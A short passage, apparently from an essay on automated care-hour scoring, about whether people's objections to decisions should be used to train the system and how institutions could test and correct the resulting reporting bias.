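How much this matters in practice is unknown. A woman whose care hours depend on a score is probably thinking about those hours rather than how her objection might affect next year's model. Dai and colleagues treat the effect of incentives on reporting as an open research question. An institution could test this effect by telling a random half of the people preparing to object that their objections may be used to train the system, then comparing how many in each half go ahead and how many of their objections prove correct.

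For now, institutions should rule on an objection before asking permission to train on it, so that nobody has to give up privacy to get a correction. People who agree will differ from those who refuse, which creates another reporting bias, so the developer would still need a random audit.
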